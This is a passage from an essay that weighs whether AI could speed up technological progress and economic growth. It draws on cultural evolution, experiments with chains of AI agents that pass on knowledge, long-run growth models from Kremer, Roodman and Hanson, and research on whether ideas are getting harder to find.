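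Levy's argument applies poorly to current AI because developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, which makes the models more like Amundsen than the British crews. Levy doubts that all practical skill can be put into words, so the models may still lack some of what people know. But Levy accepts that AIs could acquire culture, improve on it and end up with greater intellectual powers than people have now.

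Levy's remaining argument for optimism is that groups reason better when their members disagree, so AIs would have a reason to keep humans flourishing as a source of different views. This depends on humans providing variety with fewer resources than a more varied set of AIs would need, and Levy admits that AIs might be able to simulate the variety.

### The learning that evolution threw away

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, attributes the human leap to culture, which let people pass on much more of what they learned. Other animals also learn throughout their lives, but most of what they learn is lost when they die. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. If culture preserves only a ten-thousandth of that learning, knowledge accumulates roughly 100,000 times faster than it could through evolution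 alone.

Pope sees no comparable waste in AI training. Developers use most of their computing power for one large training run, not for millions of small learners that they then delete. They usually train a new model from scratch, but each new leading model uses far more computing power than the last. If every run is ten times as large as the one before, all the earlier runs together come to only about 11 per cent of the newest, so even perfect reuse would add little. Pope still considers a fast takeoff possible, either because AIs do AI research or because they gather their own training data. He thinks evidence for these possibilities has to come from AI itself, not from human evolution.

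The figure of 100,000 is very loose because an adjustment in a brain and a genetic change are not comparable units. The general explanation is still plausible, and it fits the evidence that culture came to matter long after brains had grown.

Pope's argument leaves out that AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, also learn while they work. An agent may discover how a piece of software behaves or why an experiment failed, but unless somebody saves this knowledge, it is lost when the session ends, much as an animal's knowledge is lost when it dies without having taught others. Companies run agents in very large numbers, so a lot of learning may be lost this way, though it is unclear how much of it would be worth keeping.

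### What copying and shared memory would change

The best answer to all these replies is that humans have achieved what they have despite severe limits on how they accumulate knowledge. They forget, age and die. Each child spends many years learning what its parents already knew, and speech conveys knowledge slowly. An AI need not have these limits, and it starts with much of what humanity has written down. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if people could transfer whole skills to one another and duplicate thousands of Einsteins.

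Henrich's model helps show which of these differences matter most. Its variables are the copying loss α, the spread of learners' results β′ and the number of learners N. An operator can copy a trained network exactly, which reduces α to zero for everything the network has already learned. With 1,000 learners and α/β′ = 7, this raises the rate of improvement about fifteenfold, from about 0.5 to 7.5 units of β′ per generation. Exact copying also removes the ceiling that appears in the model when advanced skills are harder to copy.

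But exact copies may also think alike, which would lower β′. If their results varied only a fifteenth as much as those of human learners, the whole gain from perfect copying would disappear. With α at zero, going from a thousand copies to a million would not quite double the rate.

Shared memory affects different parts of the model. It can give every agent access to the best result so far, so that they all learn from the most skilled and N becomes the entire population. But in the paper-plane experiment by Fay and colleagues, people learned less accurately when they had to study many examples, and agents with a huge archive could have the same difficulty. Agents that all consult the same archive may also end up with the same ideas, which leaves fewer to combine.

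Copying a network exactly transfers only what training has stored in it. Agents usually share what they learn on the job through text, and α can be large for this kind of transfer.

### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured the size of this effect in 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one, the player has to set two dials to match the brightness of two lamps. An agent that doesn't know the rules fails within one attempt, or "life", but nearly always succeeds when given a 300-character statement of them. Liu compared a single agent that played eight lives and remembered them all with a chain of eight agents that each played one life and left the next agent a note of at most 300 characters.

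All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. After eight generations, the chain had reached the level that the single agent reached in two and a half to four lives. Between 19 and 48 per cent of what the single agent gained from experience was lost in the chain.

To find the cause, Liu varied what the agents passed on. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, on the ten worlds where it lost the most:

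| What the playing agent has from earlier lives | Average score in lives 5–8 (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| A short note, based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A short note, based on the full record of all earlier lives | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of every life (the single agent) | 4.24 |

A fresh agent with the full record did as well as one that had lived through everything, so replacing the agent caused no loss. Most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries. Across all the worlds, a rule that one note stated correctly was still correct in the next 89 per cent of the time, but a missing rule appeared in the next note only 14 per cent of the time. The chain preserved conclusions well but lost observations whose meaning would have become clear only after several lives, because no writer knew they were important. Telling the agents to keep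 a structured list of what they had confirmed and ruled out barely helped.

More capable models handled easier worlds without loss but had the same problem in harder ones. The remedy is a complete record of what every agent saw and did, which a computer can keep but human groups never had. The record was manageable here because it covered only eight short lives. After years of work by thousands of agents, somebody would have to choose which parts to read, and some of the loss could return.

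Several groups have built shared memories of this kind. *AgentRxiv* (2025) set up a server where AI research agents post papers and search for one another's. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes EinsteinArena, a platform that stores failed attempts and partial insights as well as solutions. In *Hyperagents* (2026), a self-modifying agent built itself a memory. The agent recorded there that its 65th generation had over-corrected the instructions for one task, and the next generation used the note to fix them.

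There is some evidence that sharing experience helps AI agents. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) compared the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system in which coding agents rewrite their own code in separate lineages, with agents that shared their experience. The separate lineages found several useful tools that never reached the system's best agent. On a test of fixing real software bugs, the fifth-best sharing agent solved 58.3 per cent of the problems, against 56.7 per cent for the best agent from the separate lineages. The difference is small but in the direction Henrich's model predicts.

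*The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025) went further by training agents on a common memory of their discoveries. A solution entered the memory only if an agent's peers unanimously approved it. Mixed groups of models made cumulative gains on four reasoning benchmarks. This training matters for the argument because it turns knowledge that agents can pass on only imperfectly, as text, into knowledge that an operator can copy exactly.

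Even so, accumulation is not automatic. In the simulated societies of *TerraLingua* (2026), agents built on one another's creations and formed institutions under some conditions, but under others their societies collapsed or stopped developing. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), agents used a single budget both to act and to process the text needed to choose a peer and study its skills. They built on what their peers had learned, but the groups performed no better than independent learners with the same budget. If reading about a discovery uses as much of the budget as making it again, sharing brings no net gain. Sharing should help more when a discovery takes much more effort to make than to read about, as is true of much of what humans have written down.

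## What the long-run record of economic growth shows

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. In medieval times a doubling took centuries, and the earliest ones probably took millennia. This is the main historical evidence that technological progress accelerates. Economists can explain the acceleration by population growth, which increased the number of people who might have an idea, without assuming that anyone became cleverer. They disagree about whether growth sped up steadily for ten thousand years or only in one or two jumps. In the richest countries, growth has been fairly steady for more than a century, so anyone who expects AI to restart the acceleration needs to explain why it stopped.

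### The loop between population and ideas

Once somebody has invented the plough, a million farmers can use it as easily as ten can. A larger population therefore gets more out of each idea, and it also contains more people who might think of the next one. For most of history, as Thomas Malthus argued, the extra output from better technology supported more people rather than making people richer. The larger population then had more ideas, which raised output again.

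Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this loop into a model. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are, so twice as many people improve technology at twice the percentage rate. He also assumes that population grows until average income falls back to the level at which births and deaths balance. Land is limited, and if it accounts for a third of output, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people. Population then grows three times as fast as technology, and technology improves in proportion to population, so:

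growth rate of population = k × population

This is the growth equation with p = 2, applied to population, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. From figures going back a million years, Kremer estimated k at about 0.52 per cent a year for every billion people. The table compares the doubling times this implies with those in his data:

| World population | Growth rate at the start (model) | Years to double (model) | Years to double (Kremer's data) |
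|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 million | 0.05% | 950 | 1,100 |
| 200 to 400 million | 0.10% | 480 | 870 |
| 400 to 800 million | 0.21% | 240 | 300 |
| 800 million to 1.6 billion | 0.42% | 120 | 125 |
| 1.6 to 3.2 billion | 0.84% | 60 | 65 |

The fit is worst in the second row, which covers the Mongol invasions and the Black Death. The later rows fit best partly because recent growth rates, which are the largest, have the most influence on the estimate of k.

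In this account, technology does not accelerate by itself. When Kremer adjusted the model to fit modern growth as well, the exponent on existing technology was about 0.4. With a fixed number of inventors, this means p = 0.4 in the growth equation, so each doubling of technology would take longer than the last. Kremer also considered the opposite case, in which technology drives its own acceleration and population has no effect. The exponent would then have to be about 4, and the doubling of technology after the Second World War should have made it improve eight times as fast, but nothing close to that happened. If Kremer is right, growth accelerated because higher output supported more people, and therefore more inventors.

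### Regions that rising seas separated

World figures alone can't show that larger populations cause faster invention, because population and technology rise together. Kremer therefore looked for regions that had similar technology before they lost contact. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. If larger populations invent faster, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology by 1500, and they did. The Americas had cities and agriculture but were behind the Old World, Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians did so with far fewer tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, which has about 680 square kilometres of land, died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

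Kremer puts the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order at 1 in 24 if population made no difference. That overstates the evidence, because larger landmasses also have more plants and animals to domesticate. Tasmania is also the case that Henrich and his critics dispute. The model does much worse on quantities than on the ranking:

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model's prediction |
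|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

To match the Old World, Kremer had to make k more than six times as large as the world figures suggest. Even then, the prediction for the Americas is too low by a factor of six. He suggests that errors in the starting population and differences in land quality explain part of this.

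The separated regions are also a real example of a lead widening in isolation, since they began with similar technology and ended up with very different levels of it. Where ideas can spread, a small population need not fall behind. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which is rich because it can use technology that other countries invented.

### One curve, several eras or a single break

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to two thousand years of population estimates. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date they presumably meant as a joke. World population growth instead peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and then fell by half.

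Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, took the idea more seriously and applied it to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The series starts in 10,000 BC with 4 million people living on the equivalent of $400 a year each. Ordinary curve fitting treats every gap between the curve and the data as a separate error, but a plague in one century leaves fewer people to invent things in the next. Roodman therefore used mathematics from finance in which random shocks occur continuously and have lasting effects. The simulated histories vary widely, with the economy exploding by 3000 BC in one and still not having exploded by AD 5000 in others.

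In the fitted model, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent (p = 1.55), and output reaches infinity in 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman doesn't expect that to happen, but he takes it as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could grow enormously or collapse. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated takeoff ended in a crash.

Roodman also tested the model by fitting it to the data up to a given date and comparing its predictions with what came next, as he explains in a less technical account for Open Philanthropy. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulations that started in 1700, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also higher than the model predicted. The four figures since 1990 were all lower than predicted. A smooth curve therefore misses both how suddenly industrial growth took off and how steady it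 later became.

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) instead divides the record into eras of steady exponential growth with fairly quick transitions. Output doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it doubles every 6.3 years under industry. Growth in each era is more than a hundred times as fast as in the one before. Another jump of that size would make the economy double every one to two and a half weeks. This forecast rests on three earlier jumps, and the first is from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the human population, which are very different kinds of growth.

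Hanson's model missed the data by 1.7 per cent on average, compared with 10 per cent for a single accelerating curve, but it has more adjustable parameters. Hanson infers industry's 6.3-year doubling time, which nobody has observed, by assuming that the move from farming to industry is very gradual and reaches its midpoint in 2020. By then the fitted curve has output doubling every 12 or 13 years, whereas the last doubling before 2019 took 19 years. Another version gives industry a more familiar doubling time of 15 years, but it needs an extra era, starting in 1730, that Hanson finds hard to interpret.

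His most useful suggestion may be that a new era can begin with a fast-growing activity that is at first too small to affect total growth. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took about a century to double. Christiano makes a similar point about AI. If the automated part of the economy doubles every year or two, it could add more than five percentage points to overall growth by the time it makes up a tenth of output.

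Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, defends a third reading in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel found almost nothing to suggest that this continued an older trend. The rise could just as well have been a one-off change. He examined several archaeological datasets, which he considers better grounded than Kremer's figures, and found that they fit steady acceleration slightly less well than the alternative. He thinks growth in each era most likely varied erratically below some rough maximum.

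In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mainly tested Kremer's claim that the growth rate rises in exact proportion to size. Growth still accelerates towards a singularity if the rate rises less than proportionally, as in Roodman's own estimate. He accepted that the acceleration may have come in episodes, but this wouldn't make the future any more stable, since Hanson's eras could follow one another faster and faster. Christiano objected that three separate exponentials fit the period since 1500 very badly, even though they have more parameters than one curve and that period has the best data. He also distrusts population estimates from radiocarbon dates, because changes in how people live also change what they leave behind.

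### How much the ancient figures can support

Kremer, Roodman and Hanson all depend on much the same numbers for the distant past. Kremer took most of his from a 1978 population atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Estimates of output before 1800 are mostly population multiplied by a subsistence income, so they have the same weaknesses as the population estimates.

In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane (2021) describes the pre-1500 figures in McEvedy and Jones's atlas as little more than guesses for most countries. McEvedy and Jones gave 35 per cent of countries the same growth between AD 1 and 1000. They also defended a low world total for AD 1 by arguing that it better fitted the "exponentially rising curve" they expected, so fitting a curve to their figures risks circular reasoning. Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000–400 BC to one speculative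 paragraph in an older book.

Whether population growth accelerated in the first millennium depends heavily on the estimate for AD 1. The atlas's figure of 170 million implies that population grew by about 0.038 per cent a year over the previous ten thousand years and by 0.044 per cent over the next thousand, a slight acceleration. The demographer John Durand gave ranges with midpoints of 300 million for AD 1 and 310 million for AD 1000. Those midpoints imply growth of only 0.003 per cent a year in the first millennium, less than a tenth of the rate over the previous ten thousand years.

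Some conclusions hold despite errors of this size. If population had grown at the farming era's rate between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, it would have multiplied by more than 10³⁰, so average growth before farming must have been far slower. Growth also became much faster around the Industrial Revolution. It therefore sped up at least twice, but the data are too uncertain to show whether it was also speeding up in between.

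Better curve fitting won't solve this. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a critique of such forecasts, argues more generally that anomalies are bound to appear when somebody fits a single model to so many different kinds of event. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) still analyses population since 12,000 BC and suggests it as a possible pattern for the growth of AI. The analogy is weak because births, deaths and harvests shaped the population record but don't determine how quickly companies can build AI systems.

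### Why growth stopped accelerating

The loop works only if higher output leads to more people, and in Kremer's fuller model, growth itself can end that link. Population takes time to respond to higher output, so incomes rise once technology improves quickly enough. Poor families tend to have more surviving children as they become better off, but at higher incomes people have fewer, a change called the demographic transition.

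Tom Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth for Open Philanthropy dates the transition to about 1880. Output per person in the leading economies has grown by roughly 2 per cent a year since about 1900, without speeding up. Davidson favours the explanation that a rising number of researchers roughly offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If so, growth should slow as population growth does, and Davidson considers stagnation this century quite plausible.

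Roodman finds the steadiness more puzzling than the acceleration. Standard growth models produce steady growth only because economists build in a steady rate for technology or population. American population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, yet income per person has grown an average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820. Roodman thinks the steady period could be a pause. That is possible, but the demographic explanation is more useful here because it identifies the link that broke, and so what would have to replace it.

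### Whether AI would restore the loop

Davidson argues that if AI systems could replace people in both production and research, more ideas would bring more output, which would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. Human families have tended to have fewer children as they grew richer, but a richer economy would have no obvious reason to produce fewer AI systems.

Roodman gives an example of how such a loop accelerates. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. In the next generation the economy can add four units of each input instead of one, so each input triples, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36.

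Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculate that growth accelerates if two quantities add up to more than 1. The first is the percentage by which technology grows for each 1 per cent growth in research input, which is about 0.32 in the estimate they use for the US economy. The second is the percentage by which output rises when capital, including any AI workers, increases by 1 per cent. This is about 0.33 today, so the total is about 0.65. If AI could do all human work, the second quantity would be close to 1 and the total about 1.3.

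Growth could also become very fast without continuing to accelerate. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes an economy where machines can do all the work, land receives 5 per cent of income, and technology improves at a constant rate. If that rate is 1 per cent a year, output grows by 20 per cent a year, compared with 1.5 per cent when labour is fixed and machines can't replace it. Growth would then stay at 20 per cent unless the extra output also made technology improve faster.

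Erdil and Besiroglu reach a similar figure by estimating what an AI worker would cost. They put the cost of enough hardware to match one person at about $15,000, based on the hardware prices they used and a rough estimate of the brain's computing power. An economy that invested a fifth of its output could then grow by more than 30 per cent a year, even without better technology. This assumes that AI software uses its hardware as efficiently as the brain does.

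The argument doesn't require growth to have accelerated smoothly since 10,000 BC. If Garfinkel is right, it loses a long historical precedent, but people could still spend output on AI workers. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* observes that reading history as a series of growth modes leaves open whether a faster one is possible.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and find none decisive. They take regulation seriously, but think that holding growth down permanently would probably require lasting agreement between countries, despite strong incentives to break it and falling training costs. Land, energy and other inputs that are hard to increase quickly could also limit growth, but they complain that people who raise this objection seldom calculate how much growth the limits would still allow. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by growth above 30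 per cent a year at about even by 2100. Experts in a survey that Davidson cites gave a 90 per cent chance that growth per person would average less than 5 per cent a year over the century. However, respondents were shown growth rates only for the twentieth century and were not asked about advanced AI.

Another objection is that people may prefer goods and services from other people. This could keep human carers and musicians in work, but it matters less in research, where few customers care who made the discovery. A more serious objection is that AI might remain unable to do some essential jobs. On Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, capital's contribution has to rise from about 0.33 to more than 0.68 before growth accelerates, so AI could take over much human work without causing that acceleration.

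## Whether each discovery makes the next one easier

Even if AI systems take over research, their effect on growth depends on how hard the remaining discoveries are. Earlier discoveries make later ones easier by providing knowledge to build on, which economists call "standing on shoulders", and harder by using up the easy finds, which they call "fishing out". For example, J. J. Thomson discovered the electron in 1897 with a glass tube on a laboratory bench. To find the Higgs boson in 2012, thousands of physicists needed a ring of magnets 27 kilometres long, which they could build only because of earlier physics. They needed such a large machine because earlier physicists had already found what a glass tube could reveal.

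### The equation for producing ideas

Economists usually combine the two effects in one equation:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and L is research effort, which most studies measure by counting researchers or their funding. The constant δ sets the general pace. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ is 0.5, because some of them duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly further improvement gets harder as technology advances. When research effort is constant, the equation reduces to the growth equation dA/dt = c × Aᵖ with p = 1 − β.

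Paul Romer's 1990 growth model sets β at 0 and λ at 1, so a fixed number of researchers produces exponential growth, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate. Romer considered whether research gets harder as knowledge accumulates, but saw no sign of it in recent history. In 1995 Charles Jones pointed out that the number of researchers had risen enormously while growth had hardly changed, and proposed a β above 0. Technology can then grow at a steady percentage rate only if research effort grows β/λ times as fast. In Jones's model, funding more research can raise the level of technology, but it can't permanently raise the growth rate, which depends on how quickly the number of researchers grows.

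Old knowledge can still be useful when β is positive, because the amount each researcher adds to technology shrinks only if β is above 1.

Even then, knowledge can help research indirectly. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, note that better technology also raises output, which pays for more research. If β is 1.3, a 1 per cent rise in technology directly cuts the flow of discoveries by 0.3 per cent. But if the same rise increases research budgets by 1 per cent, and the extra funding raises the flow by 0.5 per cent, the flow rises by 0.2 per cent overall.

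### Research productivity in chips, crops and the whole economy

The best-known evidence for a positive β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines research productivity as the percentage growth of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. It estimates that number by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, so that a pay rise doesn't count as extra research.

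Their clearest case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The industry has kept up this growth, roughly 35 per cent a year, for half a century. But the number of researchers needed to do so rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year.

Agriculture shows a similar pattern. American crop yields grew by about 1.5 per cent a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort rose between sixfold and 24-fold, according to the summary in Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*. The size of the rise in research effort depends on the crop and on what counts as research. The economist Matt Clancy explains that the narrow measure covers only breeding and engineering better crops, while the broad one adds work in areas such as pesticides. Across the American economy, research effort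 has risen about 20-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed.

From these trends, Bloom and colleagues estimate β at about 3.1 for the whole economy and 0.2 for chips, assuming that λ is 1. The table shows what different values would mean for a technology that starts out growing by 1 per cent a year:

| β | Research effort needed to keep the same growth rate once A has doubled | Growth rate after a century of constant effort | Level of A after that century (start = 1) |
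|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Romer) | 1 times | 1% | 2.7 |
| 0.2 (chips) | 1.15 times | 0.83% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2 times | 0.50% | 2.0 |
| 3.1 (whole economy) | 8.6 times | 0.24% | 1.6 |

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, by about 7 per cent a year against about 5 per cent. Chips still have a lower β because the technology improved so quickly: a 7 per cent annual fall divided by 35 per cent annual growth gives 0.2. The value also depends on the unit used to measure progress. If a tenfold increase in transistors makes a chip only twice as useful, the β for usefulness is about 0.66.

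The choice of cases may also matter. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the price of artificial light, but couldn't work out which research to count, because better generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all made light cheaper. Their method works best for fields that depend mainly on their own research, and it may miss those that gain most from discoveries made elsewhere. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models such gains by having research in one field make research in others more productive.

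### Doubts about the economy-wide estimate

For the whole economy, A is total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) fits the equation to the same American data. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent. Because both rose fairly steadily, their correlation is 0.974, and it is almost impossible to separate the effect of more researchers from that of more advanced technology. A high λ with a high β fits about as well as a low λ with a low β. The 67 years of data are only about as useful for separating the two effects as three independent observations would be.

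The best fit has β at 5.4 and λ at 1.3, with standard errors of 2.5 and 0.8. The ratio λ/β is much more certain, at about 0.25, give or take 0.06, provided that extra research speeds up progress at all. It means that 1 per cent growth in research effort eventually goes with 0.25 per cent growth in technology. (The published β of 3.1 implies 0.32, the figure that Erdil and Besiroglu used when they calculated whether AI would make growth accelerate.)

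The ratio is enough to predict growth when research effort rises steadily, but not when effort suddenly jumps, as it might if AI systems joined in. If effort rises tenfold overnight, with λ at 1 and β at 3.1, progress is at first ten times as fast. If both numbers are halved, the ratio stays the same, but progress is only about three times as fast. Erdil and colleagues cite two reviews of many earlier estimates, which found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research effort and only weakly diminishing returns as the stock of ideas grows. That points towards lower values of both λ and β than the American data suggest.

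A more basic problem is that Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out a λ of 0, which would mean that research effort made no difference to American productivity. If research effort made no difference, a fit this good would still turn up about 13 per cent of the time. They conclude that anyone who believes the growing number of researchers drove productivity must believe it for other reasons.

New technologies rarely appear without somebody working on them, so the count of researchers is probably a poor measure of the effort behind American productivity. It leaves out foreign research and better scientific equipment, for example. The estimate can also change a great deal depending on what a study counts. Kremer's exponent of 0.4 on existing technology corresponds to a β of 0.6, far below 3.1. Kremer treated everybody as a potential inventor, and the world's population has grown much more slowly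 than the number of professional researchers.

Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue that when research expands, it draws in people less suited to it, so output per researcher falls even if the problems get no harder. They expect this decline to be temporary.

Productivity is no easier to measure. One estimate puts Chinese productivity growth at 3.6 per cent a year between 1978 and 2004, while another, based on different output figures, puts it at roughly zero. Any β calculated from such data would depend mainly on which series the economist chose.

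### Counting patents instead of growth

Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from growth, so anything else that slows growth will look like a shortage of ideas. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, try to count ideas directly by matching patents to American firms from 1977 to 2021. They test four things that "harder to find" might mean:

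| If ideas were getting harder to find | What Fort and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Firms would get fewer patents per research dollar | Patents per dollar rose |
| Extra spending would bring a smaller increase in patents | A 1 per cent rise in a firm's spending went with 0.26 per cent more patents at the start and 0.48 per cent more by the 2010s |
| Patenting would decline among firms with the same research effort | It declined clearly in 2 of 18 versions of the test |
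| Patents would do less for a firm's growth | The link held steady or grew stronger |

Earlier studies found that patents per researcher were falling. Fort and colleagues also find a decline when they look only at publicly traded firms, but those firms hold a shrinking share of all patents.

Patent counts could rise because more patents are trivial or because the patent office has become more lenient. Fort and colleagues therefore also count "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. The telephone and the typewriter score highly on this measure. According to Asterisk, firms now produce about three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977.

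This is good evidence that research hasn't become less fruitful in absolute terms, but it is weaker evidence against Jones's equation. In Romer's model, patents per researcher rise in proportion to the stock of ideas if each patent adds one idea to it. Asterisk reports that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending rose by about 50 per cent, though this estimate is very uncertain. If the stock of ideas tripled over the same period, β would be about 0.6, well below 3.1 but above 0. On the same assumption, the threefold rise in breakthroughs would fit Romer's β of 0. Nobody knows how much the stock grew, or whether a patent today adds as much to it as one did in 1977.

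Research has also moved into new fields. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 to 12 per cent, while the share held by firms in information, management and professional services rose to about two-thirds. Bloom and colleagues mostly followed particular technologies for decades, whereas Fort and colleagues followed all firms as they changed what they worked on. Research could therefore be getting harder within each field while inventors keep finding new ones. If so, β for the whole economy depends on how often new fields open up.

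If ideas aren't scarcer, something else must have held growth back. Asterisk blames markets, citing research showing that individual firms' productivity has grown as fast as before, but that less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones. Fort and colleagues find that growth unconnected with a firm's own patents was low after 2002, and suggest that firms may be gaining less from one another's ideas. These explanations may account for some of the slowdown in the whole economy, but they do much less to explain Moore's law, because the number of transistors on the best chip doesn't depend on which firm has the largest market share.

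Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity in private firms has been falling by 8 to 10 per cent a year. If that were right, managers should have noticed and cut their research budgets, but they increased them. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) finds that the return on an extra dollar of research in American manufacturing roughly doubled between the 1970s and the 2010s.

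They think each result also goes out of date sooner. Firms should keep adding research until an extra dollar just pays for itself, so a doubled return suggests that the cost of holding research results has risen. Interest rates and after-tax research costs fell, so the likely cause is faster obsolescence. For example, VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program launched in 1979, soon had more than 18 rivals, and Lotus replaced it as market leader within a few years of 1983. Research can therefore pay well for a company while adding less to the economy, because some of the company's gain comes at its rivals' expense. High private returns are thus compatible with a fairly high β, but this also undermines the claim that researchers themselves have become much less effective.

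### Combining old ideas

The main argument for a low β is that people can combine existing ideas into new ones. Thomas Edison got the idea for a domestic electric lighting network by combining the light bulb with the way companies already distributed gas. When the Hubble telescope's first images came back blurred, scientists sharpened them with existing algorithms, which doctors later adopted for early screening.

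In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman compared the development of new ideas to plant breeding, where crossing existing varieties produces new ones that can be crossed in turn. A thousand ideas form 499,500 pairs. If each pair takes one researcher a month to try, a thousand researchers need about 42 years to try them all, and each new idea they find can be paired with the original thousand. In Weitzman's account, the supply of possible ideas never runs out, and the capacity to work through them eventually limits growth.

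It doesn't follow that β is 0, because researchers probably try the most promising pairs first. In a 2001 study of patents, Lee Fleming found that unfamiliar combinations were less useful on average than familiar ones, but their usefulness varied more, so they produced more breakthroughs as well as more failures.

AI could help with this limit, since it can consider far more combinations than people can and rank them before anyone runs an experiment. The early evidence is mixed. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025 in which researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6 per cent. Some of the difference in output may be because productive scientists adopt new tools sooner, and the range of topics could have narrowed because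 AI works best where there is already plenty of data. But after AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, supplied missing data by predicting the shapes of proteins, scientists moved into neglected areas and did more basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown.

Competition could also push research towards less risky projects. In a model by Bazzichi and colleagues, a firm chooses how far apart the ideas it tries to combine should be. Distant combinations fail more often but bring larger advances, and a successful firm has a monopoly until somebody else improves on its invention. AI makes all combinations easier, especially distant ones, so firms at first become more ambitious. But AI also helps their rivals, which shortens monopolies and makes risky projects less worthwhile. Once AI does enough of the work, firms may return to smaller, less risky improvements. Technology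 can still advance faster overall, because these improvements come more often. This result is theoretical and depends on the model's assumptions about profit, and it might not apply to a company that uses its discoveries mainly to improve its own AI.

### The burden of knowledge

Research can also get harder because each generation has more to learn before it can contribute anything new, even when plenty remains to be discovered. Benjamin Jones (2009), a different economist from Charles Jones, calls this the burden of knowledge. Researchers can respond by studying longer, or by specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams. Benjamin Jones found that inventors' age at first invention and the size of their teams have both risen.

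A later start to researchers' careers can't on its own explain much of the 18-fold rise in the number of people needed to sustain Moore's law. If researchers retire at 65 and begin inventing at 30 instead of 25, each loses only an eighth of a career. Specialisation may reduce productivity more, because a specialist is less likely to know the idea from a distant field that would solve the problem, and members of large teams spend time explaining things to one another.

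The burden of knowledge is the obstacle that AI looks best placed to remove. Developers can copy a trained system exactly, so it has to learn the material only once, and a single system can draw on many specialities. If this burden is an important part of β, then β should be lower for AI systems doing research than for human researchers, and those systems would also gain immediately from skipping the training that people now need.

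*Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space* (Ganguli, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers a related explanation. As inventors spread out into new areas, their inventions become more valuable but harder for others to absorb. The paper attributes about 40 per cent of the long-run fall in American research productivity to this, and part of the rest to fishing out and the burden of knowledge. The 40 per cent figure comes from a model fitted to past trends, so it is a rough guide at best. AI might make inventions easier to absorb too, since it can read and explain work from distant fields.

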